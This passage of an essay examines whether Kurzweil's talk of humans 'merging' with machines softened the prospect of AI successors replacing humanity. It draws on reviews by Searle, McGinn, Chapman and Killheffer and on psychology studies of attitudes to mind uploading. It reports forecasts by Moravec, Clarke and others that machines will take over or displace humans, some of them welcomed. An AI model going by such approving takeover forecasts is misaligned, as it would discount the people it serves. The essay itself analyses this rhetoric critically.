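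In "The Web Within Us", Kurzweil introduced merger by citing devices that doctors were already giving to patients. He wrote that enhancing the brain with implants "has already begun", and predicted that in the 2020s implants would not be only for people with disabilities. Lyons also went from treatment to enhancement, in a single sentence saying that artificial hips "restore" the body's functions and neural implants will "enhance" hearing, vision and memory.

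The medical examples are evidence that electronics can work with living nerves. They also attract moral approval, because hardly anyone objects to helping a deaf person hear. A reader who approves of the cochlear implant may feel inconsistent objecting to leaving biology altogether if that is only a later stage of the same treatment.

Searle criticized this reasoning as a slippery-slope argument in his review for The New York Review of Books. The argument held that since implants can already take over some functions of the nervous system, nothing should prevent doctors from gradually replacing the whole brain. Searle thought it undermined Kurzweil's main thesis, because a cochlear implant helps by having the right physical effect on the auditory system, whereas Kurzweil held that a mind is a matter of computation and could run on any suitable hardware. A successful implant therefore does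 not show that a person could live as software.

Searle was right that the examples support only connecting devices to a living brain. Kurzweil needed a separate argument for leaving the brain behind. Such arguments exist, including Chalmers's case of Dave, whose neurons surgeons replace a few at a time. But a reader who went straight from the deaf patient to the uploaded mind would have missed that the patient's case doesn't support uploading.

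Presenting implants as a first step does not always reassure people. Joy also saw early signs of the process in the devices people were putting into their bodies, and they made him more uneasy. He accepted Kurzweil's sequence of steps but described it in harsher terms, writing that "we will gradually replace ourselves with our robotic technology".

### Getting used to it

Joy had dinner with Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, and raised the passages that had disturbed him. He trusted Hillis's knowledge of computing and physical science more than anyone else's. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not entirely surprised, because he had seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's book. Hillis had said there, "I'm as fond of my body as anyone", but added that he would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

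Hillis's remark about silicon gives a reason for merging. He says what he would give up and what he would get, so a reader can decide whether the exchange is worth it. His remark about getting used to the changes only predicts how people will feel, and people have also got used to many bad changes, such as living under dictators. He also doesn't say who will get used to the changes. If those who object die and their successors are increasingly machines, eventually everyone will be comfortable with the result, whether it was merging or replacement.

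Moravec gave Platt the same answer about people who did not want his future, and The Christian Science Monitor used "get used to it" in the headline of its article about Kurzweil. In his prologue, Kurzweil asked whether people had the psychological capacity for all the good things to come, answered "Probably not", and then said that this might change as well. If the technology changes what people are able to enjoy, their later contentment is weak evidence that they chose well. Kaczynski had expressed a similar fear in the passage that Kurzweil quoted, where he wrote of engineering people to be happy with a life that had no purpose.

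Describing a change as gradual can also stop people from looking for a stage at which they could refuse it. Joy made this point about technology in general, writing that a series of "small, individually sensible advances" could add up to great danger. Hillis was probably right that the changes would be gradual, and that is one reason to worry about them.

### The marriage on the jacket

The jacket of the 1999 edition described a future "marriage of human sensitivity and artificial intelligence" that would improve the way we live. Publishers usually write jacket text, so it is weaker evidence of Kurzweil's intentions than the prologue, though more people read a book's jacket than the book itself.

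"Marriage" is more misleading than "merger", because both partners normally agree to a marriage and both still exist afterwards. The phrase also implies that each side has something the other lacks, with people supplying the sensitivity and machines the intelligence. But Kurzweil expected machines to show emotions and to claim spiritual experiences of their own, so by 2099 they would have little need of people for their sensitivity.

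The jacket also mentioned a world in which the difference between man and machine "blurs". The difference could blur because people merge with machines by filling themselves with electronics, or because machines become so lifelike that nobody can tell them from people. In the second case, machines could replace everybody however blurred the difference became. According to the jacket, the distinction would be blurred enough for us to believe machines that claimed to be conscious, which requires no change in people.

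Penguin Random House still describes the book in nearly the same words, though it has dropped the date of 2020 for machines that match the brain. It prints a comment by Bill Gates that computers and the species that invented them "grow ever closer". The description keeps the marriage and the promise that in Kurzweil's hands the new millennium "no longer seems daunting", which comes close to making the softening a selling point.

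### What the authors disclosed

Kurzweil did little to hide the prospect of replacement. His book's subtitle was *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*. Readers could learn from the table of contents, which summarised the population of 2099, that ordinary biological people would become a marginal group. He also used the word "replace" in the epilogue and quoted Kaczynski's warning at length.

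Kurzweil did not say how many of the software-based humans had, like Molly, once been people. He may have had no figure in mind, or may have thought the difference unimportant. But because he used the same noun for those who had been people and those who had not, a reader could easily miss this important omission.

Moravec's writing shows that replacement can be softened without any talk of merging. He called the loss of all paid work "retirement" and the successors "children". He told Platt that an intelligent household robot would explain why something its owner wanted to do was a bad idea, "because it loves you". He also belittled what people would lose, asking whether anyone really wanted "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?"

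These expressions make replacement sound pleasant, but they do not conceal it. Retired people have given up their jobs to others, and parents expect their children to outlive them. Both comparisons therefore imply that the older generation departs, while "marriage" and "merger" do not. *Wired* also printed a statement above Platt's article that robots would "displace us as the dominant form of life on Earth".

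Moravec drew harsh criticism despite his soft wording. Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a long essay, and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused him of "irresponsible optimism". But Moravec remembered the hostile reviews as a minority. In a passage of *Robot* that Easton reproduced, he mentioned "many nice reviews" of *Mind Children* and "an angry few". If his memory was accurate, most reviewers liked a book that openly forecast replacement, so an author did not need the language of merger to be well received.

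### Whether blurred words suit a blurred process

Kurzweil's vocabulary has a serious defence. Molly moved from her brain to computers in portions over about a decade, and there is no date on which she stopped being a person and a machine took her place. A writer who said that a machine had replaced her would be inventing one. "Merge" and "blur" describe what happened to her more accurately than "replace", which might also mislead readers into thinking that she had died and a robot had taken over her life.

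This is a good defence of the words as descriptions of one person's life, but it works less well for a whole population. A census can count children even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. Molly is hard to classify, but George is not, because he never had neurons. Kurzweil could have been vague about Molly and still said roughly how many inhabitants of 2099 had a history like George's. His phrases would fit equally well whether nine in ten of those inhabitants had once been people or only one in a thousand.

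The defence also assumes that merging goes as smoothly as it does for Molly. If uploading kills the patient, as Searle thought it would, the process only looks blurred to everyone else.

### How reviewers took the books

The clearest case of a reader missing the prospect of replacement is a 1988 review of Moravec's *Mind Children*. Kirkus Reviews said that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec "opts for symbiosis". The reviewer mentioned robots that people would operate from a distance, computerized glasses that would keep the wearer from getting lost, and immortality through robotic copies of our minds. Moravec had written about all of these, but he had also forecast that humanity's artificial offspring would usurp humanity. The attractive material about merging seems to have distracted the reviewer from this main forecast. The review is evidence that talk of merging can obscure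 replacement, though it shows this for only one reader, and Moravec had not hidden anything.

Talk of a "merger" did not persuade McGinn (1999) that Kurzweil was forecasting something other than the displacement of humans. In *Hello, HAL*, he reviewed Kurzweil and Moravec for the *New York Times* together with *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld, the director of MIT's Media Lab. He thought the three books covered much the same ground and summed up their message as "The future belongs to the robots". He described Moravec's future as one of "gradual replacement", but rated Kurzweil's book the best of the three.

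McGinn did not exactly accept the outcome either. He called Moravec's account "good knockabout stuff" and found it heady and unnerving, but enjoying a forecast as entertainment does not mean accepting what it predicts. Four days later Moravec wrote to the newspaper (*Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*) and attacked McGinn's use of the Chinese Room, so the two men were soon arguing about whether machines could understand anything.

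In March 1999 Gary Chapman, who directed a technology project at the University of Texas, read Kurzweil and Moravec as saying that machines would supersede the human species. In his Los Angeles Times column, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, he even suggested that the machines might keep people as pets. The three books had prompted a symposium at Indiana University, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which drew more than 300 people. Chapman admitted that the title might seem prejudicial but thought Kurzweil's and Moravec's arguments justified it.

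The symposium's organiser, Rob Kling, complained about a different omission. He asked, "Where do super-intelligent machines come from?", and whether they grow, spring up or are made by companies. Kurzweil had called his prologue "An Inexorable Emergence", a title that doesn't mention anyone building the machines. Such language hides the choices that lead to an outcome, even when the outcome is clear. It may have influenced readers more than "merger" did, because people who think nobody can prevent something have little reason to reject it, whatever it is called.

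The best direct comparison of the two vocabularies is Killheffer's *Books*, a column in *Fantasy & Science Fiction* that reviewed both Moravec's book and Kurzweil's. Killheffer wrote that he had championed artificial intelligence for as long as he could remember and had cheered when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He expected both books to inspire him, but he felt a powerful resistance to Moravec's future and, "to a lesser extent", Kurzweil's. He found Moravec's long-range forecast more radical and more worrying.

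Killheffer's reaction fits the charge, since he objected less to Kurzweil's forecast, which used gentler language. But he may have been responding to what each man predicted rather than how he described it. People can live on as machines in Kurzweil's future, while most of them die out in Moravec's. Kurzweil's language also didn't win Killheffer over. He thought the most important question Kurzweil had overlooked was "Why would we want to?", and that Kurzweil relied too heavily on inevitability and gave too little credit to human choice.

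Killheffer also described a 1962 essay in which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke announced, "bluntly and brutally", that "the machine is going to take over". Clarke accepted this calmly, asking why the species should expect to be immortal when no individual is. His example shows that some people can accept replacement even when it is stated plainly. The charge that talk of merging hid replacement holds only if some readers were less calm about the prospect than Clarke, and accepted merging only because they did not think of it as replacement.

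### Signs that softening worked

The most explicit description of a reader being soothed is in the Christian Science Monitor's interview with Kurzweil. Its writer called the idea of recreating a scanned brain in a computer shocking, but added that Kurzweil's "calm, assured prediction" of what would follow made it "sound less threatening". The writer attributed this to his manner and did not mention his choice of words. A calm man who spoke of "replacement" might have had some of the same effect, as Moravec did with Platt, who found him friendly and good-humoured even when he was talking about human extinction.

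Some depressed readers, however, had concluded that human beings were coming to an end. The book's talk of merging had neither hidden that possibility from them nor made them feel better about it. Kurzweil mentioned these readers to Lyons in November 1998, before the book was published, and later to the Monitor. He said they were mistaken because humans would merge with machines, but he did not say how many such readers there were or whether this explanation cheered any of them up.

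After a member of an online discussion forwarded the *Forbes* interview, another member, who signed his emails Hal, quoted Kurzweil's answer about merging with machines and remarked that it sounded "very similar to Hans Moravec". Hal already knew Moravec's ideas, which would have made the resemblance easier to spot. A reader who didn't know them might have taken the same answer as proof that Kurzweil disagreed with people like Moravec.

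Some readers heard merger as a threat. The New York Press (1999) summed up Moravec's message as "evolve or die", with uploading as the way to evolve. A person who agrees to merge on those terms understands the prospect of replacement and is trying to escape it, which is close to Warwick's reason for putting implants in his own arm. The charge that talk of merging hid the prospect of replacement does not fit such people.

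Others rejected Kurzweil's whole picture. Searle summarised Kurzweil as saying that people and machines will have no conflict "because we will all soon" become machines. Searle's wording is harsher than "merge", and Kurzweil called the review a "distorted caricature" in a reply in The New York Review of Books. Stalder (2000), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, found the book as annoying as it was interesting, and a better guide to the strange world view of some computer scientists than to the future.

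Nearly all these readers noticed that biological humans would lose their place, and few welcomed it. This is strong evidence that merger language did not generally hide the outcome. But reviewers are paid to read closely, and several knew the subject well. Someone who bought the book because of its jacket, felt reassured and set it aside would have left no record of their reaction.

### What scholars made of the rhetoric

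Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave a different account of the books' appeal in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, who felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a new one in which the faithful would have perfected bodies. In the robotic version, people need to escape their weak biological bodies, and uploading takes the place of resurrection. Geraci also argued that such popular books help win prestige and support for research in robotics and artificial intelligence.

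If Geraci was right, the end of biological humanity was part of what attracted sympathetic readers, so the authors had no reason to hide it. Moravec gave this reading some support. He had grown up Catholic and later rebelled, and he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways "not so different from those of early theologians". But the comparison suits Molly much better than George, because the faithful expect a new life after the apocalypse and would find little comfort in a new world filled with beings who had never been among them. Geraci's evidence also came from what the authors wrote, which does not establish how their readers responded.

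The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to *Mind Children*. She had been enjoying Moravec's robots until she reached his proposal for moving a mind into a computer, which struck her as a nightmare. She could not understand how an intelligent man could believe that a mind can be separated from its body. Hayles was disturbed by merging, whereas the charge that talk of merging hid the prospect of replacement assumes that people find merging the gentler idea.

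### Experiments on attitudes to uploading

Psychologists have since studied why uploading repels some people and attracts others. Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, led four studies, including a pilot, with 952 participants in total. Participants read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, then judged his action. According to Kaj_Sotala's *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018), people who valued moral purity and were more prone to sexual disgust condemned uploading more strongly.

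Older participants condemned it more than younger ones, and people familiar with science fiction tended to approve of it more. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including differences in personality and in how rationally people tend to think, as Kaj_Sotala also noted. Many people therefore share Hayles's reaction, and it need not come from misunderstanding the argument.

Laakasuo's group later surveyed 1,007 people for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023). People who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered were the least likely to approve of uploading. Earlier research had found that approval rose with fear of death. Another of Laakasuo's studies, covered in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, found more support among manipulative people who think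 the ends justify the means. Laakasuo said he became curious after spending much of his adult life around transhumanists, whose values seemed to him very different from other people's.

These results suggest that readers' existing beliefs and interests strongly affect how they judge a forecast. A science-fiction fan with no belief in an afterlife would probably have been more open to Kurzweil's 2099 than a religious reader, whatever words Kurzweil used. But the studies examined which people approve of uploading and did not compare the words "merger" and "replacement". The story was about one man who moves into a computer, and someone could approve of his choice and still be horrified at a world run by machines that had never been people.

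These studies also cannot show how people reacted in the 1990s. The participants answered some twenty years later, after many more films and novels about uploaded minds. The effect of age is especially hard to apply to earlier readers. Older people may condemn uploading because they grew up in an earlier time, in which case the public of 1999 was probably more hostile than today's, or because people become more hostile as they age, in which case the public of 1999 may have been no different. A survey that questions everybody at about the same time cannot separate these explanations.

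Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts about 2099, including the numbers of former humans and invented minds, and changing only the label. One group would read about a merger, another about a replacement, and a third would get no label. The researchers would ask everyone whether the outcome was acceptable and who they thought would still be alive. If the merger group approved more but gave the same answer about who was left, the word "merger" would have made the outcome more acceptable without hiding it. The word would have hidden the replacement if that group wrongly believed that most people had survived.

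The closest thing to such a test in the period was one Joy tried on his friends. He handed them Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage about machines taking control, and watched their faces as they discovered that the Unabomber had written it. Only the name they attached to the passage changed. Joy did not report what they said.
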